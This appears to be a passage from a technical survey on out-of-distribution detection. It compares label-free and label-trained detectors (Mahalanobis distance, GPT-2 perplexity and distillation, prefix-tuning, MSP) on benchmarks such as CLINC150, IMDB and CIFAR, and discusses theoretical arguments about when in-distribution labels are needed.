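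Xu and colleagues compared detectors on individual queries. A question about how to solve algebraic equations begins like many ID queries. The best single layer of BERT accepted it, but the Mahalanobis detector flagged it. All the detectors accepted "what oil is best for chicken", probably because CLINC150 has a recipe intent with many questions about cooking chicken.

### The gap on CLINC150

With base-size BERT on CLINC150, Podolskiy and colleagues' detector is 15 points ahead of Xu and colleagues', but labels are not the only difference between the two pipelines:

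| | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the ID queries | Predicting intents | Predicting hidden words, then recognising public text |
| Additional text | None | 15,000 public sentences |
| Means | 150 | 1 per layer |
| Layers | Last | All 12 |
| Final score | Smallest distance | Weighted sum of distances |
| AUROC | 97.3 | 82.1 |

Only the first and third rows involve labels. The third probably matters little, because a single mean worked nearly as well as 150 on a fine-tuned encoder. The gap therefore most likely comes from how the encoder was trained, along with the differences unrelated to labels.

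An experiment that isolates the labels would fix the encoder, the layer, the token, the number of training steps and the final score, and vary only how labels enter. It would compare a frozen encoder, one trained on the ID queries to predict hidden words and one trained on them to predict intents. Each would get a detector with one mean and another with a mean per intent. Published results for BERT on CLINC150 already suggest some of the values:

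| Training on the ID queries | One mean | One mean per intent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Predicting hidden words | 77.8 | – |
| Predicting intents | – | 97.3 |

The left-hand figures come from Xu and colleagues and use 12 layers. The 75.5 is Ren and colleagues' class-conditional score for pre-trained BERT. If these figures carried over to a common pipeline, further training on the queries would add about 1 point and training on their labels about 20. The comparison between predicting hidden words and predicting intents matters most, because both encoders are trained on the same queries but only one is trained with the labels.

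On the same pre-trained BERT, Ren and colleagues' relative score reached 92.0 using labels only to compute the class means. The effect of training the encoder with labels could therefore be about 20 points or about 6, depending on the score, so the experiment should include more than one. It would also be useful to add cluster assignments as a fourth kind of training target, to test whether the encoder needs correct labels or just a task that spreads the queries out.

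### Language models as label-free detectors

Xu and colleagues' detector is also weak for a label-free method on CLINC150, where the plain likelihood ratio of two small language models had already reached 91.4. Two later detectors use GPT-2, a next-token language model whose smallest version is about the size of BERT-base.

Wu and colleagues use distillation. They fine-tune GPT-2 on the ID texts and call it the teacher. A student with random initial weights then learns from the same texts to reproduce the teacher's predictions and some of its intermediate representations. The OOD score is the student's average surprise per token:

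$$d(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\text{student}}(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The reason for the detour is that a pre-trained model may find OOD texts easy to predict, because it has read similar texts before. A model trained only on ID texts doesn't have this problem but learns less about language. The student is meant to combine the advantages of both. Wu and colleagues also re-ran Xu and colleagues' detector using BERT with masked-word tuning only:

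| Detector, no ID labels | CLINC150 | SST | ROSTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Mahalanobis distances | 77.5 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 89.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 |
| GPT-2, trained from scratch on ID texts | 91.7 | 96.6 | 99.1 |
| Distilled student | 92.5 | 98.0 | 99.1 |

The model trained from scratch beat the fine-tuned one on all three data sets, which supports the concern about pre-training. Starting the student from GPT-2's weights instead of random ones lowered its AUROC on SST from 98.0 to 94.1. On ROSTD, every label-free detector in the table is within about two points of the 99.8 that RoBERTa reached with labels, so the large gap is specific to CLINC150.

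The Mahalanobis detector did better on AG News, a collection of news articles, beating the student on three of the four topics when each was used alone as ID data. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the articles' widely varying length, which makes average surprise fluctuate more. With only one ID topic, the marginal and class-conditional scores are identical, so topic labels could not improve the fit.

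Ouyang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On Prefix-tuning for Lightweight Out-of-distribution Detection*, leave GPT-2 frozen. They place a set of trainable vectors, the prefix $\theta$, before the text in every layer and adjust them until the ID texts become as probable as possible. The score compares the probability of a text without and with the prefix:

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x;\theta)$$

The prefix raises the probability of ID texts more than that of OOD texts. Their version with labels trains a separate prefix $\theta_k$ for each class and uses the one that suits the text best:

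$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \max_k \log p(x;\theta_k)$$

Both versions have 300 prefix vectors in total, so each of CLINC150's 150 intents gets two. This is close to the controlled experiment, because the language model, the number of trained parameters and the type of score stay the same. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on CLINC150 and on a background shift from IMDB film reviews to Yelp reviews of businesses:

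| Detector | ID labels | CLINC150 | IMDB, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, re-run | no | 83.7 | 97.4 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | no | 90.7 | 88.9 |
| GPT-2, one prefix | no | 92.8 | 99.3 |
| GPT-2, one prefix per class | yes | 94.3 | 99.6 |
| BERT, Mahalanobis | yes | 97.4 | 97.0 |
| BERT, energy | yes | 97.6 | 76.5 |

Labels add 1.5 points to the prefix detector on CLINC150, well above the variation of about 0.2 between runs. On the film reviews they add 0.3, though there was less than one point left to gain. Separate prefixes also made the ID queries of CLINC150 much more predictable, but made the film reviews hardly more predictable. This supports Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that labels carry more information when there are 150 classes than when there are few.

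The 1.5-point difference measures only one way of using labels. Each prefix represents its own intent, much as a class mean does, and nothing trains the model to tell intents apart. Fine-tuning does train BERT to tell them apart, and its Mahalanobis score is 3.1 points higher than the labelled prefix detector's. But such training does not guarantee a better detector. Ouyang and colleagues also used prefix-tuning to build an intent classifier, and its energy score reached 92.4, slightly below the prefix detector without labels.

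All these figures depend on some OOD data. Ouyang and colleagues chose when to stop training, and settings such as the prefix length, by the AUROC on a validation set that included 100 OOD queries for CLINC150 and 10,000 Yelp reviews for IMDB. A developer without such examples might get somewhat lower results. In another variant, they trained a second prefix on 250 OOD queries, which raised the AUROC on CLINC150 from 92.8 to 95.4, a larger gain than the detector got from 15,000 intent labels.

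The prefix detector makes errors because it processes queries from left to right. The OOD queries it missed often began with the same two words as many ID queries, such as "can you" or "what is". Those words raise the ID probability before the model reaches the part that makes the request unsupported.

The advantage of BERT with labels on CLINC150 shrinks from about 15 points to 4.6 when it is compared with the best of these label-free detectors. A modest number of labels may close part of that gap. In the few-shot experiments, RoBERTa with a shrunken covariance reached 94.8 from five labelled queries per intent, 750 in total, while the prefix detector reached 92.8 from 15,000 unlabelled queries. The encoders differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a developer with only unlabelled queries should consider labelling a few per intent before building a label-free detector.

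## Kinds of shift, and when theory says labels are needed

Suppose a company has a large pile of unlabelled film reviews. It could use them to build a sentiment classifier, which separates praise from criticism, or a genre classifier, which separates comedies, dramas and thrillers. Then two new texts arrive. One praises a documentary, a genre missing from the pile. The other summarises the plot of a comedy and offers no opinion. The documentary review is OOD for the genre classifier but ordinary input for the sentiment classifier, and the reverse is true of the plot summary.

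A detector built only from the unlabelled pile gives each text the same score whichever classifier the company chooses. If the documentary review scores higher, the ranking is right for genre and wrong for sentiment. Over many such pairs, the AUROC values for the two tasks add up to 100, so a detector that gets 90 on one task gets 10 on the other. A better encoder can raise one value only by lowering the other. The detector could score both kinds of text above ordinary reviews, but it would then reject many texts that the classifier in use can handle.

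The usual definition of label-free detection leaves this choice open. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) defines an anomaly as a text that does not fit "some unknown normal condition or pattern" shared by most of a collection. One of its examples is an abusive text among film reviews. But a collection of polite reviews of comedies and dramas has several patterns, and nothing in the texts determines that politeness is the relevant one.

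Deciding which grouping of the texts is wanted requires information from outside the texts, but this can be much less than a label for every text. *Which Clustering Do You Want?* (2014) groups reviews that differ in both topic and sentiment. Each standard clustering algorithm it compares produces one grouping. The paper's own algorithm produces several dimensions along which the reviews could be divided, and a person picks the one for topic and the one for sentiment. This gives two different groupings of the same reviews without the person labelling any of them.

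### Confidence and density under two kinds of shift

In the example, genre is a background feature for the sentiment classifier and a semantic feature for the genre classifier. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compares two detectors that should react differently to changes in such features: MSP from a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned with labels, and the perplexity of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the ID texts without labels. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so both rank texts in the same order. The two models are about the same size, with 110 and 117 million parameters.

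If the background features are independent of the semantic features and have the same distribution in every class, their density is the same factor in every class's likelihood. That factor cancels in Bayes' rule, so an ideal classifier's confidence doesn't depend on the background. The density of the whole text still includes the factor, so it does depend on the background.

Arora and colleagues illustrated this with two Gaussian classes in 200 dimensions, some semantic and the rest background. MSP could not detect a shift in the background features, however far they moved them. Mahalanobis distance can detect such a shift with or without labels, so the labels do not cause MSP's failure. With 160 background features, a shift of half a standard deviation in each adds 40 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives an AUROC of about 90 with either one mean per class or a single mean for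 all the data. In a real system, the Mahalanobis score has this advantage over MSP only if the encoder still represents the background.

The experiments on real text used 14 pairs of data sets, two with a semantic shift and 12 with a background shift. DBPedia contains descriptions from Wikipedia in 14 classes. SNLI, MNLI and RTE contain sentence pairs, and the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the pairs and the change in the classifier's accuracy on the new data.

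| Shift | ID data | OOD data | Perplexity | MSP | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | News, 5 topics | 36 other topics | 60.2 | 78.9 | – |
| Semantic | DBPedia, 4 classes | 10 other classes | 75.4 | 88.8 | – |
| Background | SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| Background | IMDB | Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | −0.1 |
| Background | Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 |
| Background | SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
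| Background | MNLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |

MSP did better on both semantic pairs, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs, all except the pair MNLI and RTE. Across the 12, perplexity scored 87.9 on average and MSP 67.4. Several of MSP's worst results came where the classifier was still accurate, so its confidence was justified. For such shifts, Arora and colleagues suggest that making the classifier work across domains may be better than rejecting the input. Rejection makes more sense for SNLI and RTE, where accuracy fell from 90.1 to 67.5 per cent.

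MNLI also allows a test very close to the film-review example, because its sentence pairs come from different genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. Arora and colleagues used each of five genres in turn as ID data and each of the other four as OOD data, which gave 20 pairs. Across these pairs, AUROC ranged from 60.6 to 92.7 for perplexity and from 45.3 to 59.2 for MSP. Accuracy was 82.5 to 88.4 per cent on the training genre and 80.6 to 87.8 per cent on the others. A label-free detector would therefore flag many inputs that the classifier handles almost as well as those from its training genre, although the same flags would be correct if the task were to recognise genres.

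### How far the split predicts the winner

The kind of shift predicts which detector does better in 13 of the 14 main pairs, but in only 4 of 8 further tests on challenge data, which researchers write to exploit a model's weaknesses.

| ID data | Challenge data | Shift | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Sentence templates (HANS) | Background | 98.3 | 55.0 |
| MNLI | Short negation added | Background | 44.5 | 60.5 |
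| MNLI | Phrase repeated five times | Background | 19.6 | 51.6 |
| MNLI | Spelling errors | Background | 43.9 | 57.7 |
| MNLI | Short true phrase added | Background | 42.4 | 61.7 |
| MNLI | Antonyms | Semantic | 4.5 | 55.3 |
| MNLI | Numerical reasoning | Semantic | 27.5 | 75.8 |
| IMDB | Reviews edited to reverse the sentiment | Semantic | 53.5 | 63.7 |

Perplexity fails badly when the texts contain repetition, because repeated words are easy for a language model to predict. Adding "and true is true" five times gives a sentence pair lower perplexity than real ID data. A simple classifier based on word counts can detect these changes. It separated every MNLI challenge set from the ID data with an AUROC of at least 97.3, but unlike the two detectors, it was trained on examples of each kind.

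Whether the edited IMDB reviews count as a semantic shift depends on the definition. Annotators changed as few words as possible to turn praise into criticism or the reverse. Arora and colleagues count this as a semantic shift because the words that signal sentiment have a new distribution. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, the edited reviews are not OOD, because each is still either positive or negative.

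The result also depends on the model. With a larger RoBERTa, MSP did much better on the IMDB and Yelp pair and closed the gap with perplexity, but its result for unseen news topics hardly changed. Arora and colleagues suspect that the larger encoder represents some of the background.

Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because the two detectors also use different networks and different scores. Chen and colleagues applied one score to the same encoder before and after fine-tuning, so their experiment is more informative on this point. They found the same division between background and semantic shifts.

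### Labels as edges in a graph

Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, try to derive the value of labels mathematically. They start with a graph whose points are the ID images and all their altered versions, such as crops or blurred copies. Without labels, two points have a strong connection if they are likely to come from the same original image $\bar{x}$:

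$$w^{(u)}_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\left[T(x \mid \bar{x})\, T(x' \mid \bar{x})\right]$$

Here $T(x \mid \bar{x})$ is the probability of obtaining $x$ by altering $\bar{x}$. Labels add connections between points that come from different images of the same class:

$$w^{(l)}_{xx'} = \phi_u\, w^{(u)}_{xx'} + \phi_l \sum_{i} \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x},\, \bar{x}' \sim \text{class } i}\left[T(x \mid \bar{x})\, T(x' \mid \bar{x}')\right]$$

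The constants $\phi_u$ and $\phi_l$ set the weight of each part.

The next step turns the graph into representations. The weights form a matrix $A$, and dividing each entry by the square roots of the two points' total weights gives the normalised matrix $\tilde{A}$. The spectral decomposition finds the best approximation of $\tilde{A}$ with only $k$ dimensions:

$$\min_{F} \; \lVert \tilde{A} - F F^\top \rVert^2$$

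Each row of $F$, after rescaling, is the representation of one point. Strongly connected points get similar rows, so the additional connections bring the representations within each class closer together. Minimising a particular contrastive loss with a neural network gives the same representations. This training uses no OOD images. An OOD image's representation is computed from its similarity to the ID images, recorded in a second matrix $\tilde{A}_{OI}$.

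To measure detection, Du and colleagues use the error of the best linear classifier that separates ID from OOD representations, a method called linear probing. They derive an upper bound $\overline{R}$ on this error and compare its value without and with labels:

$$G = \overline{R}^{(u)} - \overline{R}^{(l)} \;\ge\; \frac{C\,\phi_l}{N+M}\left[1 + \lVert \tilde{A}_{OI} \rVert^2 \left(2N^2 - \lVert \tilde{A} \rVert^2\right)\right] \lVert q \rVert^2$$

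There are $N$ ID and $M$ OOD points, $C$ is a positive constant, both matrices come from the unlabelled graph, and $q$ records how strongly each ID point is connected to the labelled images of each class. This simplified form also assumes a large gap between the leading eigenvalues and the rest. According to Du and colleagues, labels then help most under three conditions:

1. The ID points have few connections without labels, so $\lVert \tilde{A} \rVert$ is small.
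2. The OOD data are close to the ID data, so $\lVert \tilde{A}_{OI} \rVert$ is large.
3. Each ID point has strong connections to labelled data from different ID classes, so $\lVert q \rVert$ is large.

The first condition has almost no influence on the bound. The eigenvalues of a normalised matrix of this kind lie between −1 and 1, so $\lVert \tilde{A} \rVert^2$ is at most $N$, which is negligible next to $2N^2$ unless the data set is very small. The second condition is the useful one. In a small simulation with three classes of 40 points, labels reduced the probing error from 0.09 to 0 for near OOD data. For far OOD data, the error was 0 even without labels.

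The right-hand side of the bound is always positive, so labels should always help somewhat. That doesn't fit the text experiments in which fine-tuning with labels made texts from other corpora harder to detect. One reason is that $G$ compares upper bounds on the error, and a lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower error. Another is that the labelled graph keeps the unlabelled connections, whereas ordinary cross-entropy fine-tuning has no term that preserves what the encoder represented before.

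### Gains on near and far data

Du and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100 with and without labels. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the ID images from 300,000 random images, and tested it on other OOD data. Labels raised the AUROC by 12.3 points for near OOD data (CIFAR-10) and by 6.06 points for far OOD data. This agrees with the second condition.

These gains come from a detector that has seen OOD images. When the linear classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 images instead of random ones, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 85.9 without labels and only 3.1 points higher with them. The unlabelled representation therefore contained much of the information needed for detection, but training on random images did not teach the classifier to use it. Balachandran's newsgroup experiment showed the same problem. A classifier trained on OOD posts succeeded, while detectors fitted only on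 ID data were close to chance.

The nearest-neighbour score needs no OOD images, so it is closer to the Mahalanobis detectors in this respect. Du and colleagues report its AUROC as well:

| OOD data | CIFAR-10 as ID, no labels | CIFAR-10 as ID, labels | CIFAR-100 as ID, no labels | CIFAR-100 as ID, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR set (near) | 82.0 | 90.9 | 58.6 | 74.3 |
| SVHN | 88.1 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 86.3 |
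| Textures | 78.3 | 92.9 | 61.7 | 81.1 |
| Places365 | 86.9 | 92.7 | 70.7 | 85.3 |
| LSUN, resized | 85.9 | 92.8 | 57.9 | 85.9 |
| LSUN, cropped | 93.2 | 95.0 | 75.5 | 83.2 |

With CIFAR-100 as ID data, labels add 15.7 points on the near OOD set and an average of 12.4 on the five far sets, a much weaker contrast than with linear probing. The effect of labels also varies greatly among the far sets, with a gain of 28.0 points on resized LSUN images and a loss of 7.5 on SVHN. For a distance score, whether OOD data are near or far is therefore a poor guide to how much labels will help in a particular case.

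### The argument from label blindness

Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that detection without labels must sometimes fail completely. An encoder trained without ID labels still needs a task, which they call the surrogate task. It might be to predict how far an image has been rotated, or to recognise two altered versions of the same picture. Their argument has four premises:

1. The input consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$.
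2. The surrogate task depends only on $x_1$.
3. Training yields the most compressed representation $z$ that still contains everything the surrogate task needs.
4. The class labels depend only on $x_2$.

Compression here has an exact meaning. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ measures how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$, and it is zero if the two are independent. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y_s)$$

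where $y_s$ is the answer to the surrogate task and $\beta$ sets the value of predicting it. All representations that are sufficient for the task have the same second term. The best of them therefore has the smallest first term, and any information about $x_2$ would only increase it. It follows that $I(x_2;z) = 0$.

For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent coin tosses, and let the surrogate task be to report $x_1$. The representations $z = (x_1, x_2)$ and $z = x_1$ both determine $x_1$, but the first has a loss of $2 - \beta$ and the second a loss of $1 - \beta$, so training discards $x_2$. If $x_2$ is heads for ID inputs and tails for OOD inputs, $z$ then has the same distribution for both, and every score computed from it has an AUROC of 50.

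Choosing the in-distribution data by label does not help. Yang and colleagues prove that selecting inputs by $x_2$ gives no information about $x_1$, so the encoder learns the same thing whichever classes are in the training set. Every score fails, including Mahalanobis distance, because the information is missing from the representation.

Exact independence is an extreme case, so they extend the argument with Fano's inequality, which relates errors to information. For equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, it reduces to

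$$H_b(e) \ge 1 - I(z;y)$$

Here $e$ is the error rate, $y$ is the status of the input (ID or OOD), and $H_b(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. If the representation contains 0.1 bit of information about $y$, any detector has an error rate of at least 32 per cent. With 0.5 bit, the minimum is 11 per cent. A detector that uses the information badly can have a higher error rate than this minimum.

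### Detecting held-out classes of the same data set

Common benchmarks can hide this failure because OOD images from another data set differ in many ways unrelated to the labels. Yang and colleagues therefore proposed the Adjacent OOD benchmark, which randomly holds out a quarter of a data set's classes as OOD data and repeats this with three different selections. They argue that such overlap is a risk in practice because no finite data set is certain to contain every class. For example, a collection of diseases compiled today cannot include diseases that appear later.

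They tested photographs of faces with seven expressions, of cars in 196 models and of food in 101 categories, and added the CIFAR sets for comparison. Two of the label-free detectors use the marginal Mahalanobis score. One takes its representation from SimCLR, which learns to match altered versions of the same image, and the other from a network that predicts rotation. The AUROC values were:

| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
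|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, trained with labels | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 78.3 |
| Marginal Mahalanobis, SimCLR | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 | 77.6 | 70.2 |
| Marginal Mahalanobis, rotation | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 71.1 | 47.9 |

On faces and cars, both Mahalanobis detectors are close to chance, as the theory predicts if the surrogate tasks require little knowledge of expressions or car models. On the CIFAR sets, whose classes look less alike, SimCLR is only about 8 points behind MSP. SimCLR with a nearest-neighbour score also scored 98.1 or more when the ID data were faces, cars or food and the OOD data came from CIFAR. The weakness therefore appears only when unseen classes resemble the known ones.

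The detectors differ in their scores as well as their encoders, so MSP's lead of 14 to 17 points on the first three sets does not isolate the value of labels. A Mahalanobis score on the label-trained network would have made the comparison cleaner. Even with labels, MSP wrongly accepted 88 per cent of the unseen expressions and 81 per cent of the unseen foods at a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of ID images.

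Yang and colleagues also tested CLIPN, a pre-trained model that compares images with class names and needs no labelled ID images. With the scoring rule that worked best for cars and food, it reached 81.1 on cars and 84.9 on food, well above MSP, but only 44.2 on faces. Its pre-training captions often name a car's make and model, but images with "angry" in the caption often show no human face, and one shows a fist. Pre-training can thus provide knowledge of the classes if its data use the class names the same way the task does.

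### The same argument applied to labelled training

If compression removes whatever a training task does not need, training with labels must remove something too. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) works out what is lost when all the training data come from a single domain, such as satellite photographs. The training images all share the features that mark them as satellite photographs, so these features do not help to tell a forest from a river. A fully compressed representation would discard them, and the detector could no longer tell when an image came from another domain.

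They fine-tuned a ResNet on 11 such data sets, each time holding out a third of the classes. The average AUROC, with one atypical data set left out, was:

| Detector | Unseen classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, pre-trained encoder | 65.1 | 99.6 |
| MSP, fine-tuned | 78.3 | 87.4 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 78.4 | 94.4 |
| Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned | 76.1 | 91.1 |
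| Pre-trained filter, then fine-tuned nearest neighbour | 75.8 | 99.2 |

Pre-trained and fine-tuned RoBERTa showed a similar pattern on other corpora and unseen news topics. The last detector starts by rejecting images that lie far from the training data in the pre-trained encoder's space, using a threshold that accepts 99 per cent of the training images. The fine-tuned network then scores the rest. Chen and colleagues' detector, GNOME, also combines two encoders, but it averages their scores, so a poor score from one can spoil a good score from the other.

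The experiments do not show that labelled training removes domain information completely. With images of colon tissue as ID data, MSP wrongly accepted 53 per cent of images from other domains, but the Mahalanobis score on the same network accepted only 12.5 per cent. The network therefore still held most of the information needed, but MSP did not use it. *Domain Feature Collapse* acknowledges that it did not measure the amount of information directly and that compression may be partial in practice.

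*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) connects this loss to neural collapse. In the limit, every image of a class has the same representation, and the $K$ class means span only $K-1$ dimensions. All other directions have zero variance, and the paper argues that changes of domain no longer change the representation. The Mahalanobis score magnifies small deviations in low-variance directions, so it can still work near this limit, but at the limit there are no deviations to magnify. RoBERTa fine-tuned on CLINC150 has evidently not reached this limit, since OOD queries stood out in directions beyond the first 150.

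### Is a pre-trained text encoder compressed in this way?

Neither Du and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues test text, and text encoders fit the premises of label blindness less well than the image networks do. SimCLR and the rotation network each learned one narrow task from the ID images, whereas BERT learned to predict hidden words in a huge and varied collection of text. Filling the gap in "the film was a complete ___" requires representing whether the reviewer liked the film, and filling the gap in "___ me a joke" requires representing what the speaker wants. A representation without sentiment or intent would not be sufficient for this task, so compression alone is no reason to expect the encoder to lose these features.

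A poor result from a pre-trained encoder does not prove that the encoder lacks the information needed to detect the shift. On unseen news topics, the Mahalanobis score on pre-trained RoBERTa was close to chance, but the nearest-neighbour score was not. Any diagnosis of label blindness should therefore use more than one score.

Xiao and Fan provide broader evidence on label-free detection in text, although their benchmark does not hold out classes to test label blindness. They combined frozen representations from models ranging from GloVe and BERT to LLaMA 3 with many kinds of detector. Representation quality had a large effect on performance. On representations from large language models, complex neural detectors did no better than simple ones such as nearest neighbour. This suggests that a developer without labels should try a better encoder before a more elaborate score.

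The premise becomes more realistic if the encoder trains further on a narrow task. Xu and colleagues' public-text tuning is an example, because the task requires almost no knowledge of intents. If the encoders had kept only the information that task needs, detection on CLINC150 should have become much worse, but it improved. They evidently kept most of what they had learned in pre-training, though longer tuning might change this.

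### Are labels ever independent of the rest of a text?

For faces, independence is a plausible approximation, since the same person can smile or frown. In text, topic and intent influence most word choices, so a task that involves predicting words can hardly be independent of either. Even sentiment and genre are related, because "terrifying" is praise for a horror film but a complaint about a cartoon for small children.

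Independence is more plausible for labels that depend on only a word or two. "Read my friend's text message" and "send my friend a text message" differ mainly in the verb, and an encoder can predict most of the other words without distinguishing the two requests. The edited IMDB reviews are a similar case, and perplexity separated them from the originals with an AUROC of only 53.5. A label-free detector may well miss most shifts this subtle. Labels for the supported intents do not guarantee detection either, since Podolskiy and colleagues' detector had them and still accepted the request to read a message.

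Frozen LLaMA models detected held-out banking and travel intents well without any ID labels, which contradicts the claim that detectors without labels are strictly blind when whole intents are held out. These tests resemble the Adjacent OOD benchmark in design, since the ID and OOD queries come from the same domains but belong to different classes.

### Does failure on some set of labels matter?

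Yang and colleagues conclude that no single label-free method can work for every possible set of labels. This is hard to dispute mathematically, because any encoder that compresses its input loses some distinctions between texts, and classes could be defined by those distinctions. For example, texts with an even number of letters could be one class and texts with an odd number another. A label-free detector would probably fail on this task, but the task has no practical use.

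A developer has one set of labels in mind, so the theorem matters only if label-free detection fails for that set. Yang and colleagues accept label-free detection when the surrogate task is closely related to the labels, when all the expected OOD data differ plainly from the ID data, or when confusing a new class with a known one does no harm. For example, a system that only has to detect whether a patient has any disease can safely treat a new disease like a known one.

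Checking whether a detector is insensitive to the intended classes requires a test that depends on those classes. The Adjacent OOD benchmark requires labels on the training texts, because the developer has to find and remove every text of a held-out class. Writing some unsupported requests by hand takes less work, and it requires a list of the supported intents but no labels on the training queries. With 200 of these requests and 200 unused ID queries, an AUROC of around 85 would have a standard error of about 2 points.

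Such a list also settles questions that labelled examples leave open. A one-sentence description of the intent "send a text message" determines whether the assistant should accept a request to read one, even when a thousand queries with that label do not. In the film-review example, the company could resolve the conflict by deciding which classifier it wants and writing down the classes. It would still need to pass that decision on to the detector, which it could do through class names, a few labelled reviews, or a small test set used to choose among several label-free scores.
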